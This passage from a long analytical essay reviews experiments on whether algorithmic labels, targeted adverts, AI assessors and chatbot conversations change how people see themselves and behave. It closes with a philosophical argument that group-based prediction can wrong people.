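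The experiment shows that a model's stereotypes can end up in what people write about others, and so in the public image of a group. It does not show how often this happens with ordinary chatbots, because the researchers made the assistant biased on purpose. It also did not measure whether the students saw themselves differently. With the neutral assistant, only 39% chose a stereotypical job, so a well-designed assistant might weaken stereotypes. But each group had only about 40 students, so the gap between 39% and 45% is roughly two people.

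## Whether people come to see themselves as the algorithm labels them

Unlike Hossain and colleagues, some researchers have tested directly whether a label changes how people see themselves. They tell people how a program has supposedly classified them, then ask them to describe themselves. Often no program has classified anyone, and the researchers assign the labels, or the explanations of them, at random. If the groups describe themselves differently, the label or its explanation is the likely cause.

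### Adverts as labels

Companies choose behaviourally targeted adverts based on what people have searched for, read or bought online. These adverts rarely describe the person who sees them, but someone who knows why they are seeing an advert for an expensive restaurant can infer that the advertiser thinks they have expensive tastes. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, call this an implied social label. In four studies, they found that people adjusted their view of themselves to match the label.

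Psychologists already knew that explicit labels can have this effect. In an article for The Conversation, the three researchers cite a classic study in which people who had given to charity were more likely to give again if someone called them charitable.

Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one of the four studies, in which 188 college students spent ten minutes online, much of it on websites they chose themselves. They then all saw the same advert for an invented restaurant, Eatery 21, which promised "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". Researchers told one group that the advert matched their browsing, told another that it matched demographic facts such as their age and gender, and gave a third no explanation. The students then rated how likely they were to buy a discount coupon for the restaurant.

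Students in the browsing group were more likely than the others to say that the advert implied they had sophisticated tastes in food, and more likely to want the coupon. The demographic group was no keener on the coupon than the group given no explanation. In another of the studies, people who thought that an advert for a green product reflected their online behaviour felt more environmentally conscious and were more likely to donate to an environmental cause. The university reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so they may be too small to matter in anyone's life, even if they are statistically reliable.

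All the students saw the same advert, so the difference between the groups came from their beliefs about why they were seeing it. Many people outside the laboratory have no such belief. Advertisers often mark targeted adverts with a small blue triangle, but surveys at the time suggested that few people knew what it meant. Like members of an opaque category, someone who takes a targeted advert for an ordinary one receives no label from it.

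The label also had to be plausible. Adverts for outdoor products had no effect on participants who had no interest in the outdoors. A month of tent adverts should not change how someone who detests camping sees themselves, but it might make someone who has enjoyed the occasional night in a tent feel like an outdoor type. Implied labels therefore seem better at strengthening what people already partly believe about themselves than at persuading them of something new.

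People can be lenient when they judge whether a label is plausible. In *Adding Insult to Algorithm*, Petro (2020) cites interviews with users who had looked up the interests an advertising system had assigned them. When the system was wrong, many tried to think of reasons for its mistakes.

### Why demographic targeting did not work in the same way

According to Summers and colleagues, people change their view of themselves only when a label tells them how an outsider rates their own level of a trait. An advert that matches a student's browsing seems to do this, because someone has apparently watched what she does and drawn a conclusion. If she learns instead that the advert went to women of 20, she finds out what the advertiser thinks of women of 20. The advertiser appears to know only her age and sex, which she already knew.

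This suggests that people can set a stereotype aside fairly easily when they recognise it as one. The student can accept that most women of her age like such restaurants but say that she doesn't. A conclusion drawn from her own behaviour is harder to dismiss, because she has to decide whether the program or her view of herself is mistaken.

But the experiment does not rule out that stereotypes change people's self-concepts. Sophisticated taste in food is not a well-known stereotype of students of either sex, so the demographic group did not face a stereotype in the usual sense. Its members also saw only one advert, whereas the gay man in Appiah's example passes muttering strangers every day. And with about 63 students in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a small effect.

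Real systems also blur the distinction between the two kinds of targeting. Dev would probably take the tent adverts as a conclusion about Dev, although the score behind them came from Ana. A generalisation about similar people then looks like a personal finding, and people are most likely to believe it in that form if Summers and colleagues are right.

Feeling more sophisticated is far from identifying with a group. Like the witty people in Appiah's example, sophisticated diners do not form a group whose members take pride in one another's successes. "Green" is closer to a social identity, because environmentalists do form such a group and might expect each other to donate. But a higher rating on a trait does not show that anyone had begun to think of themselves as a member.

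### A stereotype in the form of a personal recommendation

In *Algorithmic mirrors*, a doctoral thesis at Stanford University, French (2018) gave 117 women a career recommendation that supposedly came from their Facebook activity. French randomly recommended either a stereotypically feminine career, such as nurse or librarian, or a stereotypically masculine one, such as lawyer or chief executive. The women then rated their masculinity, leadership ability and self-confidence. Those recommended a feminine career rated themselves lower on all three.

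These women saw a familiar gender stereotype presented as a finding about themselves. The demographic advert was not presented this way. French had assigned the recommendations at random, so they contained no information about the women. A woman who thought less of her leadership ability after reading "librarian" therefore had no good reason to do so. This would meet one of the conditions for harm, because her view of herself would be less accurate than before.

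However, French compared two kinds of recommendation with each other, so the difference could mean that "librarian" lowered women's ratings, that "chief executive" raised them, or both. If "chief executive" raised them, a recommendation that defies a stereotype might help women who underrate themselves because of it.

French also asked the women why they thought they had received their recommendation. Among those recommended a masculine career, women who attributed it to something in themselves rated their leadership ability higher than women who attributed it to something external, such as how the system works. Internal explanations were more common among active Facebook users and women who considered the system objective. French infers that people's understanding of a system magnifies its effect. But the women came up with their own explanations, so their confidence may have come before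 the explanation. A woman who already considers herself a good leader will find it easier to believe that "chief executive" reflects who she is.

The career advice that Born and colleagues studied could have a similar effect if users took it as a judgement of them. Laura might conclude that she seems like someone who cares more about parental leave than about share options. If she assumes the chatbot gives everyone the same list, she has no reason to conclude anything about herself.

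### An unflattering advert

"Sophisticated" and "green" are compliments, which people may be glad to accept. For a master's thesis at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Petro tested whether an insult would have the same effect. During the COVID-19 pandemic, students sent in their Instagram data, supposedly to train a new advertising system, but Petro deleted it immediately. The students later saw three adverts, the last for ClassPass, an app for booking fitness classes. One version of this advert encouraged them not to let quarantine interrupt their workouts, while the other told them to "Put the chips down and get off the couch".

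Some students read that the system had matched the adverts to their data. Others read that it had failed to process their data and would pick adverts at random. A fifth group saw no adverts. All 120 students then answered four questions about their appearance, on a scale from 1 to 4 where a higher score meant they were happier with how they looked. The table gives the average scores.

| Advert | Students who read that it matched their data | Students who read that it was random |
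|---|---|---|
| Encouraging | 2.37 | 2.30 |
| Insulting | 2.01 | 2.62 |
| None | 2.35 (one group, no adverts) | |

Among students who saw the insult, those who read that it matched their data scored 0.61 points lower. That is about 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a large effect. The encouraging advert made almost no difference, so the results supported only half of Petro's prediction.

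Even the result for the insulted students is doubtful. Those whose adverts supposedly matched their data scored 0.34 below the group that saw no adverts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those who read that the insult was random scored 0.27 above the no-advert group. Nearly half of the gap between the two insulted groups therefore comes from the second group seeming unusually pleased with their looks, which Petro had not predicted. With an average of only 24 students in each group, chance could have produced some of this.

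The students may not have believed the explanation, either. When Petro asked how personal the insulting advert seemed, those who had read that it matched their data rated it 3.74 out of 7, and those who had read that it was random rated it 4.08. Petro suggests that people might protect themselves by treating an insult as a malfunction. But students who did that should have been less affected by the insult, and these students rated their appearance lower. For this reason, Petro treats the comparison as exploratory.

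Petro also tested whether the advert worked by making students feel watched, and whether it affected students with low self-esteem more, but found no support for either idea. Only 145 of the 298 students who began the study sent in their data, and those who did may trust such systems more than most people do.

### What users expect of their own profiles

Engelmann and colleagues surveyed 368 American social media users, who doubted that a platform's profile of them would change how they saw themselves. The researchers asked them to imagine a platform that stored everything it concluded about them, such as their hobbies, politics and personality, in one profile. The users then rated statements on a seven-point scale.

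Nearly all respondents (96.6%) wanted access to the profile. While 90.2% thought the platform should let them correct errors, only 60.2% felt motivated to do so. Most (84.1%) would compare the profile with how they saw themselves. Only 21.5% expected to reconsider their view of themselves after seeing it, and only 11.5% expected to reconsider their political position.

The survey is good evidence of what users want, but weak evidence that profiles leave self-concepts unchanged. Respondents did not see a profile, so their answers are predictions. About half (51.1%) believed that social media algorithms could accurately reflect who they were, so some may have predicted no change because they expected a profile to match how they already saw themselves. Such a prediction does not show that they could resist a wrong profile.

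Few users expected to reconsider who they were, but 36.6% agreed that an unexpected interest listed in their profile would become a new interest of theirs. Some people apparently think they could take up a hobby an algorithm suggests without seeing themselves differently.

People who do see a label may be unable to tell whether it has affected them. If an advert raises people's average rating of their own sophistication from 50 to 54 out of 100, but each person's rating already varies by about ten points from day to day, nobody could notice the change in themselves. An experiment with enough people could detect it by comparing those who received the label with those who did not.

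Engelmann and colleagues wonder whether users are overconfident. But users who believe that an algorithm has affected them have no better way of knowing what they would otherwise have thought. Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) describe people who see their feed as reflecting a self with many changing sides, and the same caution applies to them.

### Becoming more like a chatbot

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations*, found that talking with a chatbot can change how people see their own personality, though most participants said they had not noticed a change. They asked 92 American adults to rate themselves from 0 to 100 on 20 personality traits, chat with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes, and then rate themselves again. Half chose from personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were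 no object, and half from impersonal ones, such as why cats are popular on the internet. The researchers also had GPT-4o complete the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers.

Before the chat, self-ratings in the personal group differed from the chatbot's ratings by an average of about 21 points per trait. Afterwards the difference was about 19 points, a small effect of 0.22 standard deviations. In the impersonal group, the difference shrank by less than one point, which could have been chance. Of the 46 people who discussed personal topics, 33 said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. Some of them may have been right, since the average could have shifted without everyone changing.

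The chatbot did not classify anyone in this experiment. The participants who talked about their lives moved, on average, towards the traits that GPT-4o ascribed to itself, whereas a classifier would have given different people different labels. Explicit labels were also rare, as only 13 of the 1,919 exchanges mentioned any of the traits in the questionnaire. Li and colleagues compare the effect to the way friends come to see themselves as more alike.

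The experiment therefore cannot show that people adopt a machine's label, but it somewhat supports the idea that software can change a person's self-concept without a label, as in the example of the twins on the video site.

Improved mood is another possible explanation. Twelve of the traits were positive and eight were negative. If GPT-4o rated itself high on the positive traits and low on the negative ones, people whose mood improved during a pleasant chat about themselves would have moved towards its ratings without taking on its personality. Li and colleagues used only the chatbot's default personality, so they could not compare its effect with that of a gloomy or timid chatbot.

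They also report that people in the personal group became more similar to one another, based on a comparison of all 1,035 pairs among 46 people. The statistical test treated the pairs as independent, although each person appears in 45 of them, so the result looks more certain than it is.

### What research on feedback adds

Participants in experiments like these may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. A student could easily guess if she reads that an algorithm has matched her with a sophisticated restaurant and then has to answer questions about sophistication. Brotzeller and the psychologist Mario Gollwitzer ran two experiments to test how much this matters, reported in *When and Why the Self-Concept Changes in Response to Self-Relevant Feedback* (Brotzeller, 2026).

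In the first experiment, 592 people rated their ability to estimate the weights of objects and living beings, took a test, saw their actual score and rated themselves again. Some had read that the researchers expected feedback to change people's ratings, some that they expected no change, and some had read neither. Ratings changed by an average of 14.1 points out of 100 in the first group, 15.5 in the second and 16.6 in the third, differences small enough to be due to chance. If people had been trying to please the researchers, the second group should have changed the least. But two-thirds of that group still thought the researchers expected a change, so the experiment was a weaker test of this explanation than it seems.

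The second experiment stated the prediction more forcefully. Its 365 participants read either that bigger surprises would lead to bigger changes in their self-ratings or that feedback would make no difference. They rated their visual memory before and after a memory test. People whose score was further from their first rating changed their rating more, whichever prediction they had read. The prediction seemed to affect only the few participants who very much wanted to confirm or disprove it.

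These results make it unlikely that guesswork explains all the changes found after feedback. They are weaker evidence about adverts. An advert gives people less reason than a test score does to revise their opinion of themselves, so a wish to please the researchers could account for more of the change. Most people also have no settled view of how well they estimate weights, so their opinion of that skill should be easier to change than a belief about their character.

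In Brotzeller and Gollwitzer's experiments, people changed more when the feedback was further from what they had believed, but in those of Summers and colleagues, a label that was too far from people's behaviour had no effect. The difference between a test and an advert may also explain this apparent conflict, because people can dismiss an advertiser's label as a mistake more easily than a score on a test they have just taken. An algorithm's label might therefore influence people more if they believe the algorithm measures them objectively. French's finding about women who considered the system objective gives some support to this idea.

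It is unclear whether compliments or criticisms have more effect. In four studies with 1,438 participants, Brotzeller and Gollwitzer found larger changes after feedback that was worse than people expected, though the first study measured only intentions to change. Most earlier researchers had found the opposite. Li and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which criticism from AI tools that assess faces worsened people's view of themselves, while positive feedback from chatbots improved it. It is therefore unsafe to assume that people simply reject unflattering labels, although Petro's results are too uncertain to show that they accept them.

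Attention may also matter. In further studies, Brotzeller and colleagues concluded that people change their self-concept more when they reflect on feedback. Petro's participants had to look at each advert for at least ten seconds and then answer questions with the last one still on the screen. Someone scrolling through Instagram might look at the same advert for half a second. If so, seeing it once would have less effect than in the laboratory.

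The greatest weakness of these experiments is that they are short. Petro, and Li and colleagues, measured people's self-concepts in the same session as the adverts or the chat. Brotzeller and Gollwitzer regard changes after one or a few pieces of feedback as temporary and tied to the situation. In Brotzeller's example, a man who thinks of himself as introverted enjoys a party. He may decide that he likes his friends' birthday parties long before he stops thinking of himself as an introvert. That broader change would require similar experiences, repeatedly and in different situations.

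Profiling can supply that repetition, because a company that has labelled Dev a camper may show Dev adverts for tents for months. Dev might gradually accept the label, or might stop noticing the adverts. The short experiments cannot settle which is more likely, and changes in the laboratory do not necessarily add up over time. Brotzeller cites a study lasting several months in which reflection helped explain changes in how people saw themselves on only one of five broad personality traits. A better test would show some users their inferred categories for several months, hide the categories from other users, and ask both groups how they saw themselves well after the first group had stopped seeing the labels.

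## Whether people act to fit the category

The experiments with adverts and career recommendations mostly measured how people rated themselves. Conduct can change even when those ratings do not, because people can perform a script, by behaving as it prescribes, without adopting it as a guide to who they are. For example, a borrower who cuts out certain purchases only to look like a good risk is performing the script of a prudent person without adopting it.

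Some job applicants describe acting to fit a category. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of job interviews conducted by AI, drew on interviews with applicants and on Reddit comments. Nine of the applicants and 41 Reddit users described deliberately using certain keywords. One comment, in the study's paraphrase, called such an interview "less about being honest and more about hitting the right phrases". These applicants were aiming for a category they wanted to be in. People may also gradually come to fit a category that a program has already put them in, even if it is the wrong one.

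### Scores that help to make themselves true

Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested whether people behave more like a prediction about them once they know it. They had 566 people play the borrower in an investment game. An investor starts with 10 units, each worth 10 US cents, and either keeps them all or hands them all to the borrower. If handed over, the 10 units become 30, and the borrower decides how many, if any, to return. The investor gains only if the borrower returns more than 10.

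Before the game, the borrowers answered questions about 15 personal traits without knowing why. A program used 12 of the answers to predict whether each borrower would return more than 10 units (a favourable prediction) or 10 or fewer (an unfavourable one).

Bauer and Gill compared five groups. The baseline group played without a prediction. The other four groups knew about one, and differed in whether it came from the program or from human experts and whether the investor had seen it before deciding. The "experts" were 35 academics, whose judgements the researchers had condensed into a set of rules. Borrowers in these four groups stated how much they would return under each prediction before learning which one applied to them. The table gives the average amounts.

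| Who made the prediction, and whether the investor saw it | Returned after a favourable prediction | Returned after an unfavourable prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Program, seen | 13.45 | 9.13 |
| Program, not seen | 13.22 | 10.45 |
| Experts, seen | 13.77 | 12.03 |
| Experts, not seen | 13.58 | 10.74 |
| No prediction (baseline) | 12.15 | 12.15 |

Borrowers returned 10.7% more than the baseline group when the investor had seen a favourable prediction from the program, and 24.9% less when the investor had seen an unfavourable one. An investor who trusted someone despite an unfavourable prediction would therefore have lost 0.87 units on average, whereas the same investor would have gained 2.15 without any prediction.

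The change came mainly from wrong predictions. Bauer and Gill identified these by using a survey question about returning favours to estimate how each borrower tended to behave without a prediction. They counted people whose answers were at or above the median as likely to repay. These people returned an average of 13.73 units in the baseline group, but those who faced an unfavourable prediction that the investor had seen returned 9.49, or 30.9% less. People below the median returned 9.41 units in the baseline group and 12.46 after a favourable prediction, or 32.4% more. Predictions that matched a borrower's tendency made no significant difference.

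However, in the baseline group the survey question correctly indicated only 63.4% of the time whether someone would return more than 10 units, so some of the scores that Bauer and Gill counted as wrong were probably right.

Because borrowers moved towards their scores, the program's predictions were 19.4% more accurate than in the baseline group. A manager who checked its record would think the program was good at judging people, when part of its accuracy came from changing them. Dev's viewing record could also confirm a mistaken guess, even if Dev did not know about it. The borrowers' loop works only if people learn their category, as in Hacking's examples.

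### An anchor and an excuse

Bauer and Gill propose two causes. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a figure or cue just seen. A borrower who reads "10 or less" may take it as a sign of what is normal in the game and not adjust far enough from it. Moral wiggle room is ambiguity that lets people act selfishly without feeling guilty. An investor who sees an unfavourable prediction and invests anyway may be showing trust, but the borrower can choose to believe that the investor doesn't care about the money.

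Comparing the groups separates the two causes. An investor who has not seen the prediction cannot have taken it into account when deciding to invest, so the borrower has no excuse of this kind. After an unfavourable prediction from the program, repayments fell by 3.02 units when the investor had seen it and by 1.70 when the investor had not. On this reading, anchoring accounts for 1.70 units of the fall and the excuse for the other 1.32. After a favourable prediction, it made no significant difference whether the investor had seen it, which makes sense because borrowers don't need an excuse to repay more.

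The anchoring result is the less certain of the two. In the group whose investor had not seen the program's prediction, the changes were not statistically significant at the usual threshold across all borrowers, but they were among borrowers with wrong scores.

Borrowers also guessed how much the investor expected back. The average guess was 12.56 units in the baseline group, 9.14 when the program made an unfavourable prediction that the investor had not seen, and 5.79 when the investor had seen it. When Bauer and Gill took these guesses into account, the differences in repayment between the groups almost disappeared. This supports their view that predictions change behaviour by changing what people think others expect of them. But borrowers guessed after deciding what to repay, so some may have chosen a guess that justified their decision, although a small payment for accurate guesses gave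 them a reason not to.

A borrower might instead have accepted the label, concluded "I must be a selfish person" and acted accordingly. Bauer and Gill doubt this, because borrowers who trusted the prediction more did not change their guesses more. The experiment's design is another reason for doubt, since each borrower responded to both predictions within a few minutes, too short a time to come to see themselves as both generous and selfish. The borrowers seem to have acted to fit a category without believing that they belonged to it.

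The same design may have exaggerated the effect, since people who have to name two amounts, one for each prediction, may feel that the amounts should differ. Comparisons between the baseline group and the four groups with predictions are also less secure than comparisons among those four, because of the timing of recruitment. The registration of the second round, Bauer (2022), *Mirror Mirror on the Wall (Additional data collection)*, describes a plan to recruit people only for the four groups with predictions, because the first round had supplied more baseline players.

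### Why the experts' scores had less effect

Predictions from the program and from the experts had similar effects in three of the four comparisons. The effects differed only when the investor had seen an unfavourable prediction and invested anyway. Borrowers then returned 12.03 units if the prediction came from experts, almost as much as in the baseline group, but only 9.13 if it came from the program.

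The borrowers had the same excuse in both cases. They thought an investor who had overridden the experts expected only 6.37 units back, which is not significantly different from the 5.79 for the program, but they did not use the excuse.

Bauer and Gill think the reason is how much borrowers believed investors trusted each source. Borrowers considered the program and the experts about equally accurate, but they thought investors expected the experts to be right 73.1% of the time and the program only 63.6%. An investor who ignored an expert's warning would then seem to be taking a real risk out of kindness, and so to deserve something in return. Ignoring a program the investor already distrusted would seem less kind.

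Bauer and Gill call this second-order algorithm aversion, the belief that other people distrust algorithms. The belief was mistaken, because the investors expected the program to be right about as often as the experts (66.9% of the time, compared with 66%).

The explanation fits the finding that borrowers returned more when they thought the investor considered the prediction accurate. But Bauer and Gill acknowledge that people may instead enjoy proving a human critic wrong more than proving a program wrong, or may forgive a person's mistake more easily. The experiment was not designed to distinguish between these explanations. Whatever the reason, a bad score from a program was most harmful when a human had decided to give the person a chance.

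### Presenting oneself to an AI assessor

The borrowers reacted to a score they already had, but applicants usually have to act before they are scored and guess what will earn a good score. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report twelve studies with 13,342 participants. They found that people emphasise their analytical traits and play down intuition and emotion when they think an AI is assessing them.

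In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and read that either an AI or a person would assess how they approached a task. They then rated statements such as "I would figure things out logically" on a seven-point scale. Those assessed by the AI rated themselves as more analytical on average (6.00 versus 5.59, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations) and less intuitive (4.20 versus 4.82, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations). The effect was smaller, at 0.30 standard deviations, in a representative sample of 1,166 Americans. It was stronger among younger people, and knowing more about AI did not significantly reduce it.

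Besides asking people how they would behave, Goergen and colleagues tested choices with consequences. They told 1,789 people, truthfully, that their performance on a task would decide whether they could join a paid research pool. The task was to rank eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. Adding up the ranks of the four analytical traits gives a score between 10, if they take the top four places, and 26, if they take the bottom four. The median score was 18, the midpoint, for people who expected a human assessor and 16 for those who expected an algorithm. The difference is equivalent to moving one analytical trait up two places, or two traits up one place each.

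A test on the freelancing site Upwork had a similar result. Goergen and colleagues advertised two identical event planner jobs, and people who applied to the one with an AI assessor described themselves as slightly more analytical than the other applicants did. This is weaker evidence because the researchers could not fully randomise who saw which advertisement.

Two experiments tested whether beliefs about the assessor cause the effect by trying to change those beliefs. In one, some participants wrote down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong before they ranked the traits. Their median score was 20, the same as for participants with a human assessor, compared with 18 for those who expected an algorithm and did no writing task. In the other, participants wrote down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, and then presented themselves as even less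 analytical than participants with a human assessor. Many more people dropped out of the groups with a writing task, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the results strongly suggest that beliefs about AI cause the effect.

Such a shift could change who gets a job. In another study, Goergen and colleagues had 1,138 people describe themselves twice, at least four days apart, some with a different assessor each time. They calculated that if an employer accepted anyone scoring above 6 out of 7 for analytical thinking, 27% of the participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them. That figure probably overstates the assessor's effect, because people rarely give identical answers on two occasions. A better estimate would subtract the share of people who cross the threshold when they face the same kind of assessor twice.

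Employers might not avoid the problem by promising that a person will make the final decision. When participants read that an AI would do the early assessment and a human would decide, their answers fell between those of the other two groups.

### Whether this is a normative stereotype

An applicant who hides her intuition from an AI resembles the woman Ann Hopkins's colleagues wanted her to be, one who hid her forcefulness from the firm. In both cases, a shared idea of the right kind of person pressures people to conceal what does not fit. But the applicants believe only that being analytical will get them in. This is not a normative stereotype in Appiah's sense, because they need not think that anyone *ought* to be analytical.

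Applicants may also be wrong to think that an AI assessor favours analytical people. Goergen and colleagues point out that developers are building AI systems that can detect and interpret emotion. Hopkins's colleagues did hold the norm they applied to her, but a mistaken belief among applicants does not create a preference in the system that scores them.

The writing exercises support this distinction. A few minutes of reflection on what an algorithm can do removed the applicants' shift, whereas better information would not have changed the minds of Hopkins's colleagues. The belief behind that shift is a stereotype about AI assessors. Applicants apply a generalisation about machines to a particular machine, much as an employer might apply one about women to a particular woman.

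People may adapt their behaviour to AI assessment even when no AI is used. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 real applicants who had played assessment games made by the software company Equalture. Most suspected that an algorithm was largely responsible for the assessment, and those who suspected it more reported adjusting their behaviour more, though the correlation was weak (0.12). According to the Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where Klesse, one of the researchers, works, the company's software does not use AI. Ordinary software may still have scored the games, but the applicants did not know how they were assessed.

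The belief could become a normative stereotype. If nearly every applicant claims to be analytical, recruiters may start to expect it and look down on candidates who mention a gut feeling. A company could also train a program on the answers of people it had hired, which would teach the program the preference that applicants had wrongly attributed to it. The belief would then be true because people had acted on it, as with the firm that promotes only soft-spoken women. The twelve studies do not show that this has happened.

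Even without a norm, trying to fit a category can harm the applicant. If she hides a strength that the program would have rewarded, she restricts her own conduct for nothing and gives the employer a false picture of herself. Telling applicants the real criteria would reduce the guesswork, but it would also show them what to fake.

### From repeated performance to a changed self

Klesse and de Bellis describe their findings in ways that are hard to reconcile. Klesse said that candidates "present a skewed picture of who they really are", which implies that the real person stays the same. De Bellis went further in the University of St.Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour* (2025), saying, "We become what we believe AI wants to see."

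Their data fit Klesse's version better. Participants who had an AI assessor on one occasion and a human on the other described themselves as more analytical to the AI (6.00) than to the human (5.52), whichever came first. Those who started with the AI had therefore stopped playing up their analytical side by the second occasion. But a single short assessment is a poor test of how years of presenting themselves this way might affect people.

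The best evidence for de Bellis's version comes from research on identity shift, which *An Explication of Identity Shift Theory* defines as a change in oneself that results from deliberately presenting oneself through a medium such as the internet. Gonzales and Hancock ran the original experiment, reported in *Identity Shift in Computer-Mediated Environments* (2008). They asked 76 students to answer four questions as if they were extroverts or introverts. Half wrote on what they believed was a public blog and half in a private document. The students then rated their real personalities on a scale from 10 (very introverted) to 110 (very extroverted).

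On the blog, students who had played extroverts rated themselves at 76.7 and those who had played introverts at 63.3. In the private document, those who had played extroverts rated themselves lower, at 71.4 against 80.6, although that difference could have been due to chance. Gonzales and Hancock conclude that people take on a trait when they perform it in public. But about two-fifths of the contrast between the public and private conditions comes from the unexpected reversal in the private one, and each of the four groups had only about 19 students. The students rated themselves immediately afterwards, and the study did not test Gonzales and Hancock's suggestion that repeated performances could lead to lasting change.

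*Self-transformation online through alternative presentations of self* (Walther and Lew, 2022) reviews later research on when performing a trait changes how people see themselves. Feedback seems to strengthen the effect. In a 2011 experiment, people changed more when someone confirmed the trait they had performed, even if they had performed it in private. Expecting an audience matters too. In a 2006 study, people recorded one video as an introvert and another as an extrovert, then watched the researchers delete one. Their self-ratings moved towards the trait in the surviving video, which they believed others would see.

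Some evidence also suggests that people do not always come to see themselves as they present themselves. *The identity shift effect may not extend to virtual reality environments* (Dolan, 2020) reports an experiment by Jorge Peña and a colleague in which participants presented themselves as introverts or extroverts in a virtual classroom. Their self-ratings did not shift, whether the classroom was full or empty. The virtual students were motionless and gave no feedback, which may explain the result.

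The effect may also depend on how desirable the trait is. *Internalization of self-presentation may not generalize to socially undesirable traits* tested 227 Japanese students who prepared to present themselves as introverts, using a description of introversion that they considered unattractive. If its title is right, people should take on a flattering trait, such as being analytical, more readily than one they are ashamed of.

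Older research claimed that people who freely agree to argue for something they do not believe tend to start believing it. According to *When replication fails* (2024), the largest attempt to replicate this finding, a collaboration between laboratories, failed. The commentary discusses whether participants felt they had enough choice, so the failure may not refute the theory, but it makes it less certain that acting in line with a belief leads people to adopt it.

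People who knowingly game a system already have an explanation for their behaviour. Someone who knows he said "data-driven" six times to please a program has no need to infer that he is a data-driven person, an effect psychologists call discounting. Walther and Lew report that proponents of identity shift theory accept a similar limit. These proponents think a performance must draw on a person's real experience to change them, and that a deceptive one may have no effect. Walther and Lew are less sure, because early accounts of online role play describe invented characters that changed the people who played them.

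If that limit is real, the risk depends on how an applicant tries to fit the category. Some applicants use AI voice bots to deliver answers that a language model wrote, and they have little reason to see themselves differently afterwards. Another applicant might search her memory for true stories about solving problems logically, tell them under her own name and get the job. She would meet most of the conditions for identity shift, because she drew on her own past to present herself to an audience and the job offer confirmed that presentation.

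Even when people perform a role for a long time, they can still see it as separate from who they are. In *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT* (2026), participants compared their own view of how they behave at work with a profile an AI had inferred. One participant accepted that the AI was right about how much they talked in meetings, but described their structured way of speaking as professional effort and "not really who I am". In about a quarter of the comparisons (99 of 411), however, participants settled on a rating between their own and the AI's, so not everyone separated their behaviour at work from their identity so firmly.

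A performance could also become a habit without changing a person's self-concept. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) ran five studies in which people accepted or rejected proposed divisions of money. Participants who knew that their choices would train an AI behaved differently, and the change persisted as an unintended habit. Similarly, a borrower who avoids certain shops for years to protect a credit score might keep avoiding them after paying off the loan, without thinking of himself as thrifty.

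Such a borrower has kept his self-concept, but he may still have lost some self-determination. Most people would accept an hour of acting in an interview to get a good job. Goergen and colleagues cite research on gig workers, who find jobs through apps and try to "pacify" the algorithms that manage them. These workers' assessment does not end, so they must keep acting for as long as they need the income.

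## Whether prediction from group data denies people a say in how they are seen

Applicants who hide their intuition from an AI assessor expect their behaviour to affect the result. But people may have no such influence over a score that depends mainly on what similar people have done. Some philosophers' arguments imply that scoring people this way can wrong them even if the score is accurate, they lose nothing by it and they never learn of it.

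### The argument, premise by premise

Most of the argument's premises come from Valentini's account of public identity. She discusses neighbours, police officers and insurers, so applying her account to profiling programs extends it beyond the cases she discusses.

1. People have an interest in whether others' opinion of their character depends on what they do.
2. This interest matters for its own sake. It can suffer even when others treat the person well and the person suspects nothing.
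3. A prediction from group data can settle that opinion in advance, so that nothing the person does would change it.
4. Such a prediction is therefore bad for the person, whether or not it is correct.
5. Damaging this interest is wrong if protecting it was possible at a reasonable cost.
6. So an organisation wrongs people if it relies on such a prediction when it could, at a reasonable cost, have given their own conduct more influence.

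Valentini distinguishes what is bad for someone from what wrongs them, and compares this interest with the interest in having food. Going hungry is always bad for someone, but nobody has wronged them if feeding them was impossible. How much the loss matters also depends on who misjudges the person, since a passer-by does very little damage but a whole community may ruin the person's life.

### The Messiah and the power to show who one is

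To show that the interest matters for its own sake, Valentini imagines a good man called Al, whose neighbours like and respect him. Shortly before he dies, Al discovers that they think he is a Messiah, chosen by God and virtuous from birth. They would have respected him just as much if he had been unpleasant, because they would have interpreted anything he did favourably. Their opinion of him is favourable and correct, but Al now has reason to wonder whether his partner loved him or only the Messiah he was thought to be.

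Al lacks what Valentini calls transparency-appraisal power. A person has this power over an audience if that audience would reliably form a reasonably accurate picture of their character whenever they behaved openly and honestly. The power concerns appraisal properties, such as kindness or dishonesty, which evaluate someone's character or conduct, rather than descriptive properties, such as being married. It does not include fooling people, so a criminal who cannot pass as honest has no complaint.

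The picture has to be "robustly" accurate, which means that it would have been different if the person had been different. Otherwise it is accurate only by luck. In another of Valentini's cases, a university promotes a biologist called Marc, who deserves it, but the committee would have promoted him with a much weaker record because his father is a famous scientist. In a third case, a court convicts Tom, a Black man, of an assault he committed, but the judge's prejudice would have led to the same verdict if Tom had been innocent. Valentini thinks that Marc still lacks professional recognition and Tom still lacks justice, because those goods require the result to depend on what the person did.

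One could reply that Tom's trial was simply unfair, and that no special interest is needed to explain why. Valentini answers that a situation can be bad for several reasons, and that the usual accounts of unfair procedure concern what actually happened, whereas Tom's complaint is about what would have happened. This answer works well for Tom but is less persuasive for Al, who would have died contented if he had not made his discovery. Valentini accepts that examples are the only way to show that something matters for its own sake, so a reader who feels no pity for an Al who never makes the discovery has little reason to accept the premise.

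The argument also covers only some profiling, because not all profiling appraises people. A credit score can mark someone as unreliable, which is an appraisal. The video site's guess that Dev likes camping is not an appraisal, and neither is a wrong label for gender or age, though Valentini thinks people also have an interest in conveying descriptive facts about themselves.

### Wrongs that nobody notices

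Other philosophers also hold that people can be wronged without ever finding out. Beeghly (2021), in *Stereotyping as Discrimination*, gives the example of an employer who expects a young woman to have a baby within ten years, but says nothing and hires her anyway. Beeghly argues that stereotyping someone can be wrongful discrimination even if the thought is never spoken.

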